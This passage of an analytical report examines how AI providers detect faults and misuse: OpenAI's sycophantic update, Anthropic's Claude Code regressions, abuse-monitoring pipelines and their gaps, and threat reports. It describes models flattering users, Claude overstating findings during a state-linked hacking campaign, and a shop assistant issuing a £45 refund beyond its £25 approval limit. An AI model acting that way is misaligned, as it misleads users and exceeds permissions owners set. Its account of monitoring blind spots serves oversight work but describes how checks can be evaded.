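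The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had just trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval should score well on those ratings whether or not its advice is sound. A good result could show that the training had worked as intended, but not that OpenAI had trained for the right thing.

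It is harder to say how much weight the experts' doubts deserved, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one would have been a poor reason to cancel it. The doubts were still worth investigating, and a few dozen conversations in which the user was clearly wrong might have been enough to explain them.

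OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the launch. By Sunday 27 April, the update was clearly not behaving as expected. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The complete update was therefore live for about two days before any repair, and the old version was fully back after about four.

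OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

### Anthropic's Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

Claude Code is an application built on Anthropic's own platform that sends the model a programmer's requests along with instructions, files and tool results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in this application. The changes also affected the company's Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and its Cowork product. Anthropic says the API was not affected, so customers whose software called the same models directly should have seen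 no difference.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Duration | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that dropped earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting from "high" to "medium". This setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers, and at "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" had given slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests correctly showed the direction of the effect, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind.

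Anthropic announced the change in a dialog inside the program. Fortune (2026) still described it as one of several changes made "quietly", though it also reported a spokesperson's statement that the change was in the public list of updates. Many people probably dismissed the dialog without taking it in. One user, replying to a post by bcherny (Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team), wrote that he had not known about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Anthropic added reminders and a more visible way to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium until Anthropic restored the higher default.

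The reasoning bug began as an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model can take into account why it made each change. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the platform would no longer have the conversation cached anyway, so Anthropic decided to shorten the next request by dropping the old reasoning. It meant to do this once, but Claude Code kept dropping all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

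The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each request now differed from the saved version, which also caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Suppose a session has 100,000 tokens of history and saved tokens count a tenth as much as new ones. Twenty more requests would normally use the equivalent of 200,000 new tokens, but they would use 2 million if all 20 were complete cache misses.

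The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic describes a session idle for an hour as a "corner case", but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is only one heavy user, but his experience suggests that the staff who tested the program should have included people who work this way.

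Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automatic code reviewer. With the related code repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic does not say how many false alarms such reviews produce.

To make Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more. Several weeks of tests showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent fall for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how many questions this one contained, so the result could be a false alarm of the kind expected when running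 many tests. That is less likely because the fall appeared on both models, and the instruction was easy to remove.

Users again supplied the first evidence. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It published its explanation on 23 April. Rajesh Jethwa, an outside engineer, told LeadDev that this was a constructive step but came about seven weeks after the first change.

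### A customer's analysis of 6,852 session files

Before Anthropic published its explanation, a long statistical complaint about Claude Code spread online. TechRadar attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. A GitHub user, benvanik (2026), posted a copy titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had written it from his data. The complaint covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April 2026.

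The most useful measure was the number of files the model read for each file it edited. This was 6.6 up to 12 February and fell to 2.0 after 8 March. Over the same time, the share of edits made to files the model had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. A program can calculate both measures from tool and file names, without judging whether the code is good.

But most of the fall came too early for Anthropic's explanation. The ratio had dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Even in the "good" period it fell from 21.8 to 6.3 from one week to the next, so the starting level was very unstable. Cherny pointed to another change on 9 February, when the new Opus 4.6 began to set the length of its own reasoning. The timing fits, but Anthropic does not list that change among the causes of the decline.

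The complaint attributes much of the decline in quality to a change that hid the model's reasoning from the user. The share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5 per cent on 5 March to 100 per cent on 12 March, about when the author noticed worse results. According to bcherny, the change affected only the display, and an analysis of stored files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The analysis partly allows for this by estimating the length of hidden reasoning from a code stored with each block, which had closely tracked length in 7,146 cases where the reasoning was visible. The timing is still weak evidence that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, because Anthropic lowered the default effort in the same week.

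Other figures are less reliable. benvanik used a program that catches phrases such as "should I continue?" and makes the model continue. He reports that it went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he apparently wrote the program only after the behaviour began, and he does not say whether he searched older sessions for the phrases. He also reports an 80-fold rise in API requests between February and March, and attributes much of it to wasted work. But he was running many more sessions at once by March, and the February figures list only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February count is probably incomplete. Most of the January logs were lost.

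InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim. The symptoms do match, but the dates match less well. The analysis is good evidence that this customer's sessions changed, but much weaker evidence of why they changed.

### Records that could have separated the faults sooner

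The suggestions below are inferences from how each fault worked. Neither company has published the records that would be needed to test them.

| Fault | Record that might have separated it | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Server pool and length of each request | Short requests on servers meant for long ones |
| Corrupted output | Count of replies with characters from an unexpected script | A jump on TPU servers after 25 August |
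| Compiler bug | Hardware type, software version and the candidates for a sample of tokens | The most probable token missing from the list |
| Sycophancy | Model version and scores on prompts in which the user is wrong | More agreement from the new version |
| Lower effort | Effort setting attached to each complaint | Complaints concentrated among users on medium |
| Dropped reasoning | Cache misses and number of reasoning blocks, by time since the session was last idle | Repeated misses after an idle hour |
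| Length limit | Prompt version and model version | Lower scores when only the prompt changed |

A count of requests by server pool would probably have helped most. On a platform with 10 million requests a day, 0.8 per cent is 80,000 short requests on servers that should receive almost none. An engineer could see that on the first day without grading any replies, whereas a comparison of average quality would need millions of grades. The count would not show that the replies were worse, but the engineer could use it to choose which ones to test.

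A character check would also have avoided the privacy problem, because a program can count Thai letters in replies to English prompts without anyone reading the conversation. Translation requests would cause false alarms, so the operator should compare counts across server pools instead of reacting to every case. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These will not find syntax errors in code, which need a separate check.

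To detect the compiler bug, the platform could have repeated the selection exactly for a small sample of tokens and compared the two lists. This check might also have missed the bug, which sometimes changed when engineers turned on debugging tools, because the extra recording could have changed it too.

The length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so people who moved to the new model also got a new prompt. Those who stayed on Opus 4.6 got only the new prompt. Comparing the Opus 4.6 users' results before and after 16 April would have separated the effects of the two changes, provided that each record contained the model and prompt versions. InfoQ reports complaints from Reddit users that Claude Code hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect. Recording which model answered would also show how often this happens.

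Recording sycophancy takes more foresight, because somebody has to think of the trait before writing prompts to test for it. OpenAI could have written such prompts, since it had already discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

The dropped reasoning is the hardest case for a platform operator, because each request was complete and valid. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* notes that software that routes requests between providers logs a worse answer as a success. Only the application's developers knew that the missing reasoning should have been there. Anthropic was both operator and developer, so it could compare cache misses with its own code. If another company had built Claude Code, the operator would have seen one customer's costs rise and the customer would have heard that its assistant had become forgetful, but neither would have had much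 reason to connect the two.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Anthropic published its two accounts seven months apart, which could mean that its service fails more often than others or that the company is more willing to admit failures. It says it does not usually share so much technical detail. A smaller problem may get only a short notice. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces one about the model Haiku 4.5, which gave worse output in "a small fraction" of cases for about 20 hours in November 2025. The notice does not give the cause or the exact share of cases affected.

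Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of changes the companies made, which neither company gives. Three harmful changes out of 50 would be 6 per cent, but three out of 1,000 would be 0.3 per cent.

The sample also depends on users' complaints. Programmers notice when an assistant forgets what it was doing, and millions of people can recognise flattery. A fault that made a model slightly worse at reading scanned invoices in an unattended overnight job might never have led to a complaint, an investigation or a published account.

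## Detecting misuse across accounts and applications

Complaints are an even poorer guide to misuse, because someone who uses AI to commit fraud has no reason to report it. The victim may go to the police or a bank but probably doesn't know that AI was involved. Platform operators therefore do their own abuse monitoring, which covers requests, outputs and account behaviour.

### From a flagged request to a closed account

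Abuse monitoring usually has five steps:

1. Screen requests and outputs with classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories such as hate speech or fraud.
2. Combine the results for each account.
3. Compare accounts for signs that the same people control them.
4. Have a person or another model review the suspicious cases.
5. Warn the customer, restrict access or close the account.

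More than one company may screen what a customer sends. When a customer sends images to Claude through Google's platform, a Google classifier checks them for child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

Microsoft combines results on Azure into a score for each customer's pattern of use. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. A customer who repeatedly tries to get past the model's safeguards gets a higher score than one who sends a single violent message.

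Comparing accounts can reveal a pattern that no single account shows. Suppose an operator reviews any account with three alarms in a day, and five accounts have two each. None would be reviewed on its own, but if all five pay with the same card, the operator can treat them as one customer with ten alarms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that operators have to keep data for some time to make such comparisons, because the most sophisticated misuse may involve many sessions and accounts.

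An operator can also compare the text that accounts send. A common method is to cut each text into shingles, short overlapping runs of words, and calculate

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{shingles in both texts}}{\text{different shingles in the two texts together}}$$

If two sets of instructions have 100 shingles each and share 80, they contain 120 different shingles between them, so their similarity is 80/120, or 67 per cent. Google creates anonymised shingles from requests to its own frontier models, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. A match is only a clue, because thousands of honest developers may have copied their instructions from the same tutorial. A shared network address is also only a clue, because students at one university may use the same one.

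Once Microsoft has confirmed abuse on Azure, it emails the customer. It typically lets the customer explain or fix the problem first, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. AWS also emails its questions and may suspend a customer who does not reply, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A company whose registered email address belongs to a former employee could therefore lose its service over a misunderstanding.

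OpenAI may first delay a reply to a suspicious user while it runs extra checks. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken the rules, it blocks that user's identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. A mistaken block could therefore do lasting damage, and mistakes are hard to avoid when misuse is rare.

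### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags.

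The platform with 10 million requests a day would receive 100 harmful ones. The classifier would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless requests, so only 0.9 per cent of its alarms would be real. If each alarm took three minutes to review, the reviews would take about 505 hours a day, which would require 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

Catching every harmful request would raise precision only to 1 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps more. Anthropic reports in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60 per cent fewer harmless requests than before. The same reduction in this example would leave about 4,000 false alarms a day and raise precision to 2.3 per cent. Part of Anthropic's reduction came from now allowing people to use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, not from better detection.

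### Counting alarms by account

Harmful requests tend to come from the same few accounts, and an operator can use this to detect misuse. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that make 100 requests each, and ten of these accounts (1 in 10,000) make 10 harmful requests each. The overall rate is still 1 harmful request in 100,000.

If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that a harmless account gets at least *k* false alarms is

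$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.001^{\,i}\; 0.999^{\,100-i}$$

For *k* = 3 this is about 1.5 in 10,000. The table shows how the operator's choice of *k* affects the result.

| Alarms needed to flag an account | Harmful accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | About 9,500 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | About 460 | 2% |
| 3 | 10 | About 15 | Just under 40% |
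| 4 | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 96% |

With a threshold of three, reviewers would examine about 25 accounts instead of 10,000 requests. They could spend half an hour on each and finish in 13 hours of work.

This rule would miss an account that made only one or two harmful requests, however serious they were. A single request for help with a nerve agent should be enough to flag an account. The operator therefore needs a separate rule for the most dangerous categories and has to accept more false alarms there.

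The 40 per cent also depends on the errors being independent, which they often aren't. A biology teacher may ask about bacteria, toxins and the spread of disease all term. Her questions resemble the requests the classifier is meant to flag, so if one causes a false alarm, others probably will too. If the classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of her questions, then in 100 questions she would get five false alarms on average and have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least three.

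Suppose 1 account in 1,000, or 100 in total, is like the teacher's, and the false alarm rate for everyone else is slightly lower, keeping the overall rate at 0.1 per cent. The operator would flag the ten harmful accounts, 88 of the 100 accounts like hers, and about 13 other harmless ones. Precision would fall from just under 40 per cent to 9 per cent. Raising the threshold to four alarms would raise precision only to 12 per cent, because the teacher's fourth alarm has the same cause as her first three.

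Misses can cluster in the same way, because a classifier that fails to recognise one harmful request will probably fail on similar requests from the same account. The operator may therefore catch fewer harmful accounts than the ten predicted in the table.

To clear the teacher, the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as proof that she works at a school. OpenAI has programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity that grant access after a review. *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that OpenAI's systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research because the company is still adjusting them. Approval gives the operator information that is missing from the text of a request, although someone could still steal an approved account.

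### Who reads the flagged text

Because there are so many false alarms, operators increasingly use models for the first review. On Azure, AI models check a sample of flagged text by default. Microsoft adds human reviewers where necessary, such as when the automated review's confidence is too low.

An AI reviewer can greatly reduce the number of alarms people have to read. If it kept 90 per cent of the 95 real alarms and 2 per cent of the 10,000 false ones, people would have to read about 286, 30 per cent of them real. But this calculation again assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the classifier's. A model that reviews the biology teacher's questions may be misled by the same words as the classifier.

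The major platforms have different rules about who may read customers' text. The table gives their main terms in late 2026. The last row covers what Anthropic calls Covered Models, which it considers powerful enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos versions in this group.

| Platform | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Who reviews it | Who can opt out |
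|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Flagged text for human review; automated review stores none | AI models, then Microsoft staff if necessary | Approved customers can opt out of storage and human review |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers, on request |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff may read flagged traffic | Customers eligible for a new safeguards programme, until 31 December 2026 |
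| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff may read them | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other developers | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Automated systems; Google staff may read flagged prompts | Approved projects, if the developer offers this |
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and responses may be in logs for up to 30 days | Automated systems, with human review in some cases | Approved customers, with exceptions |
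| Anthropic, Covered Models | All prompts and responses, at least 30 days | Automated systems by default | Eligible customers, for a limited time |

These terms can change. AWS used to describe its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to customers' text. It now reserves the right to have staff read flagged requests to Fable. A customer who checked the terms once, for one model, could later be wrong about the terms for another.

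The platform also determines which company holds the text. AWS itself stores prompts sent to Fable 5 and does not share them with Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot compare the text of a suspicious conversation on Bedrock with one on its own platform. Google Cloud requires customers who use the same model to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when a customer opts out of human review, although it may continue automated checks. If those checks find signs of severe or recurring abuse, it may ask the customer to turn human review back on. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's opt-out for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It notifies the customer in writing and may then keep and read the text that its classifiers flag.

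Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which has the same aim as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a system that searches for patterns without letting OpenAI's staff read the text. Anthropic's customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, and alerts go to their own reviewers. In OpenAI's system, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. Customers can choose to share more if they want to appeal.

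A bank's own security staff are well placed to judge an alarm about an employee, because they know what the employee was supposed to be doing. They are less suited to this if the bank's management is behind the misuse. Anthropic's filters still check every request as it arrives, and OpenAI can act on the category and severity it receives, but neither company's staff could read the conversation to settle a disputed case without the customer's help.

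### How Clio groups conversations

Classifiers look for kinds of misuse that somebody has already described. To find others, an operator has to look at what people are doing in general. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and writes a short summary that leaves out personal details.
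2. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups those that are close together, so that requests with similar meanings fall into the same group.
3. A model gives each group a title and description, and the system removes groups that are too small or might identify someone.
4. A model arranges the groups into broader categories for staff to browse.

The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. It reproduced the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what people talk about, but it does not measure how well Clio detects misuse, which is much rarer than the topics in the test and which people may try to hide.

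Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the overall pattern broke its rules, even though no single conversation did. Clio also helped find cases where existing classifiers had wrongly flagged conversations, such as people asking for advice on their own CVs and players calculating combat scores for Dungeons & Dragons.

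Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare misuse. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of a million contains about ten, and these may concern ten different subjects. Clio is therefore better suited to finding large coordinated campaigns than lone offenders.

Clio also cannot establish intent. It might show that 500 accounts are asking for fake bank messages, but its summary of a criminal's requests could be identical to its summary of requests from a bank training its staff. For safety work, Anthropic lets authorised staff trace a suspicious group back to the accounts in it, but does not use Clio's results to punish users automatically. Ruling out automatic punishment is sensible because reviewers still have to find out who the users are and what they did with the messages.

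### What the companies' threat reports reveal

AI companies publish reports on some of the cases they have investigated. These reports are the best public evidence of how abuse monitoring works in practice, but the companies choose which cases to include.

The best-known case involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's November 2025 report, the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

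Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Its report gives little detail about the first alarm, but Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which was one sign of automation. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Some of the break-ins had already succeeded, and outsiders can't calculate how long the attackers had been active before detection because Anthropic doesn't give the date of the group's first request.

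Security specialists criticised the report. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Anthropic also had to correct an early version that gave the request rate as thousands per second. It acknowledged in the report that Claude sometimes overstated its findings, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

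These criticisms weaken the 80 to 90 per cent figure and the link to the Chinese state more than the basic claim that certain accounts were using Anthropic's model to attack computer systems. Anthropic could see that use directly, whereas the figure and the link depend on judgements that nobody outside the company can check from the report.

Stolen access keys are a different problem because the account belongs to an honest customer. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using keys stolen from Azure OpenAI customers to create content that broke its rules. Microsoft traced the activity to a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members had collected keys that customers had exposed on public websites. They sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

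Microsoft revoked the network's access and strengthened its safeguards. In December 2024, about five months after the discovery, it filed a lawsuit, and a court order allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four alleged members of the network, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An operator can revoke a key in minutes without going to court, but the legal case mattered because the people who had stolen one set of keys could steal others.

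A change in behaviour is often the best sign that someone has stolen an API key. If an accountancy firm has used its key only to process invoices for a year, and someone then uses it to generate 3,000 images in a night, the operator has good reason to call the firm. A thief whose requests resembled the firm's usual work would be much harder to notice. In 2026, Anthropic gave the theft of business customers' credentials as one reason for keeping data for 30 days, since detecting such theft requires a record of each customer's normal use.

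Operators compare accounts because misuse spread across many of them can look ordinary in each one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of roughly 670 per account would be ordinary for a busy programmer. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, data about the requests and information from other companies. Its evidence deserves some caution because the accused companies are its competitors and it has not published the underlying records.

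OpenAI's threat report of the same month describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The model refused to help the user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. Without that second request, OpenAI would have had a record of the refusal but no sign that the campaign had continued.

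### What the published figures leave out

Threat reports cover only the misuse a company has found, so they can't be used to measure how much it has missed. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. A higher number in a later period could mean that misuse had grown, that OpenAI had hired more investigators or that it had chosen to publish more cases. Companies also have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, and dramatic cases make their models look capable.

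Counts of banned accounts are more systematic but hard to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned decisions from July to December 2024. For the same months of 2025, the campaign site No AI Lockout quotes Anthropic's figures as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned decisions.

About 3.3 per cent of the 2025 appeals succeeded, overturning 0.1 per cent of all bans. Neither figure shows how many bans were mistaken, because only 3.6 per cent of banned users appealed. Many innocent people may have given up or moved to another service, while many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who never intended to appeal. To estimate the rate of mistakes, Anthropic could ask independent reviewers to examine a random sample of all bans, whether or not they were appealed.

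Outside researchers also lack an agreed way to compare detection systems. Rao and colleagues found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release are at an early stage. The companies' published policies describe the steps of abuse monitoring but give no detection rates, so a customer cannot tell whether AWS catches more misuse than Google.

### Five gaps in abuse monitoring

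Some harmful tasks consist of parts that each look harmless. A student, an engineer or an attacker might ask how a network protocol works. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an explanation of how requests that each look like ordinary research may point to a cyber attack when viewed together. Keeping records for longer helps reviewers find such patterns, but a longer history also contains more coincidences. A reviewer who searches a year of a programmer's questions will probably find a few that look suspicious side by side.

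No operator sees activity on another company's platform. If someone plans a fraud with one model and writes the messages with another, each company has only part of the evidence. The companies can share network addresses and other technical details, as Anthropic did with its partners in the distillation case. Sharing customers' conversations would raise much greater privacy problems, and a false alarm at one company could then get an innocent person banned by several.

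Legitimate and harmful uses can also produce the same text. A tester hired to break into a company's computers and report the weaknesses may ask the same questions and use the same tools as a criminal. The tester has a contract for the work, but the operator has never seen it. An agent that exceeds its instructions may produce similar traffic even though its user meant no harm. Often the operator can tell these cases apart only by asking the customer for an explanation, and a criminal can lie.

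Many end users share one application's account. If a visitor to the kitchenware shop's support chat gets the assistant to write fake bank messages, the requests reach the platform under the shop's key. With 2,000 requests a day and a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate, the shop's account would trigger two false alarms a day on average, and three or more on about one day in three, so the earlier threshold of three alarms would be useless for it. Five real alarms in one day would bring the total to about seven, which false alarms alone would reach only about once in 200 days. A customer with 2 million requests a day would trigger about 2,000 false alarms a day, too many for five real ones to be noticeable.

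Application developers can help by sending a stable code for each end user. OpenAI calls this a safety identifier and advises developers to scramble email addresses or internal user IDs to keep personal data out of it. The identifier lets OpenAI restrict a single user, after human review and warnings, for suspicious cybersecurity activity that might otherwise lead it to suspend the whole organisation. Microsoft's ordinary abuse monitoring on Azure works by customer resource, but a separate feature scores individual users if the developer sends such a code. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a routing service that passes the codes on to several model providers.

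The codes are only as reliable as the application's own accounts. The shop lets anyone chat without logging in, so it can identify a browser session but not a person. OpenAI reminds developers that even an application with proper accounts has to stop blocked users from registering again. OpenAI recommends the codes for most products but does not require them, so some applications will still send all their users' requests under one name.

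When people run open models on their own computers or rented machines, the operator of a hosted platform sees none of the requests or outputs and has no account to close. A company that rents out the machines may have records of billing and computing use, but these reveal little about whether the model is writing fraudulent messages. Police, banks and victims may then have the only evidence, such as the messages or the account where the money went.

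## Detecting failures that depend on the context of use

Reviewers looking for fraud know what kind of text to look for, but when a working model gives an honest customer a wrong answer, the reply may look exactly like a correct one. The platform operator has a record of the answer or action, but often lacks the fact or permission needed to judge whether it was wrong, which may be in a shop's policy file or a manager's instructions.

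### A missing fact and a missing permission

The kettle refund involved two mistakes. The assistant quoted the outdated 60-day return period, and it paid out £45 without staff approval, which the kitchenware shop's manager required for any refund over £25. The manager had written this rule in the staff handbook, but nobody had built it into the refund tool.

Fixing one mistake would not fix the other. If the shop deleted the old policy, the assistant would stop accepting returns after 42 days, but it would still approve a refund on its own for a £45 kettle delivered last week. If the programmers added only the £25 limit, a customer could still return a £20 toaster on day 59.

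Other applications have the same problem with different facts.

| What the operator can see | What would make it wrong | Who has that information |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that gives customers 60 days to return goods | The shop now allows 30 | The shop |
| A refund of £45 that went through without an error | Staff have to approve refunds over £25 | The shop's manager |
| A reply that a painkiller is safe to take | The patient also takes a blood thinner | The patient and the doctor |
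| An agent that deletes 200 files | Its user wanted to delete only temporary files | The user |

### Evidence that an application can collect

The application developer can collect several kinds of evidence that the operator lacks.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents and their dates | The assistant used a policy that the shop had already replaced | The list of current documents may itself be out of date |
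| Corrections by staff | An employee changed "60 days" to "30 days" | Many edits change only the tone |
| Reversed decisions | A manager granted a refund that the assistant had refused | The manager may have made an exception out of goodwill |
| Complaints | A customer noticed a wrong answer and objected to it | Customers who gain from a mistake rarely complain |
| Later outcomes | A customer never sent the goods back, or a patient fell ill | The outcome may come months later or have another cause |

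Document dates are the easiest of these to check. The shop could record the first and last day each document applies. If its programmers have turned on the optional field for search results, the kettle trace contains the identifier of the old policy. A program can then flag every reply that used a document after its last valid day. One search would find the kettle customer and everyone else who had received the 60-day answer since January.

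This check fails if the person who forgot to delete the old policy also forgot to enter its last day in the register. The shop should therefore have another check that relies on different records. For example, the finance department could list every refund paid more than 30 days after delivery. Someone still has to enter the number 30, but two departments would have to fail to record the policy change for the mistake to go unnoticed.

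Staff corrections take more sorting. Suppose employees edit 400 of the assistant's draft replies in a month. A program can pick out the edits that change a number, date, name or amount of money. If there are 60, someone can read them all in an hour or two. The shop should also ask staff to choose a reason when they reverse one of the assistant's decisions. Otherwise, when a manager refunds a loyal customer's late return out of kindness, the record will look like proof that the assistant was wrong to refuse.

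### Late labels and feedback from a few customers

In machine learning, a label is a recorded judgement of whether an output was right. Labels from real use often arrive late, so recent weeks can look better than they were. Suppose the assistant makes the same number of mistakes every week, and staff eventually find 100 from each week. They find 20 of these within a week, 60 within four weeks and 90 within 12 weeks.

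| Age of the replies | Mistakes found so far | Share usually found by then | Estimated number staff will find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 | 20% | 100 |
| 4 weeks | 60 | 60% | 100 |
| 12 weeks | 90 | 90% | 100 |

A manager who looked only at the second column would think that the assistant had improved greatly in three months. Dividing by the share that staff usually find in the same time corrects this:

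$$\text{estimated number} = \frac{\text{mistakes found so far}}{\text{share usually found by this age}}$$

The estimate for the latest week is rough, because a count of 20 varies by about 4.5 through chance alone, which makes the estimate vary by about 22. The estimate will also be wrong if the delay changes, for instance because the finance department moves its monthly check to the end of the quarter. It excludes mistakes that nobody ever finds.

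Feedback from customers has a different bias, because those who respond differ from those who don't. If *f* is the share of bad replies, and customers rate a share *r*₁ of bad replies and *r*₂ of good ones, the share of ratings that are for bad replies is

$$\text{bad share of ratings} = \frac{f\,r_1}{f\,r_1 + (1-f)\,r_2}$$

Suppose 10 per cent of replies are bad, and customers rate 20 per cent of the bad ones and 5 per cent of the good ones. Then 31 per cent of the ratings are for bad replies. If the shop makes the thumbs-up button bigger and customers start rating 10 per cent of the good replies, that figure falls to 18 per cent, even though the assistant has not improved.

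The formula also depends on customers being able to tell a bad reply from a good one. The customer with the kettle could not tell that the reply she got was bad, and she clicked the thumbs-up button.

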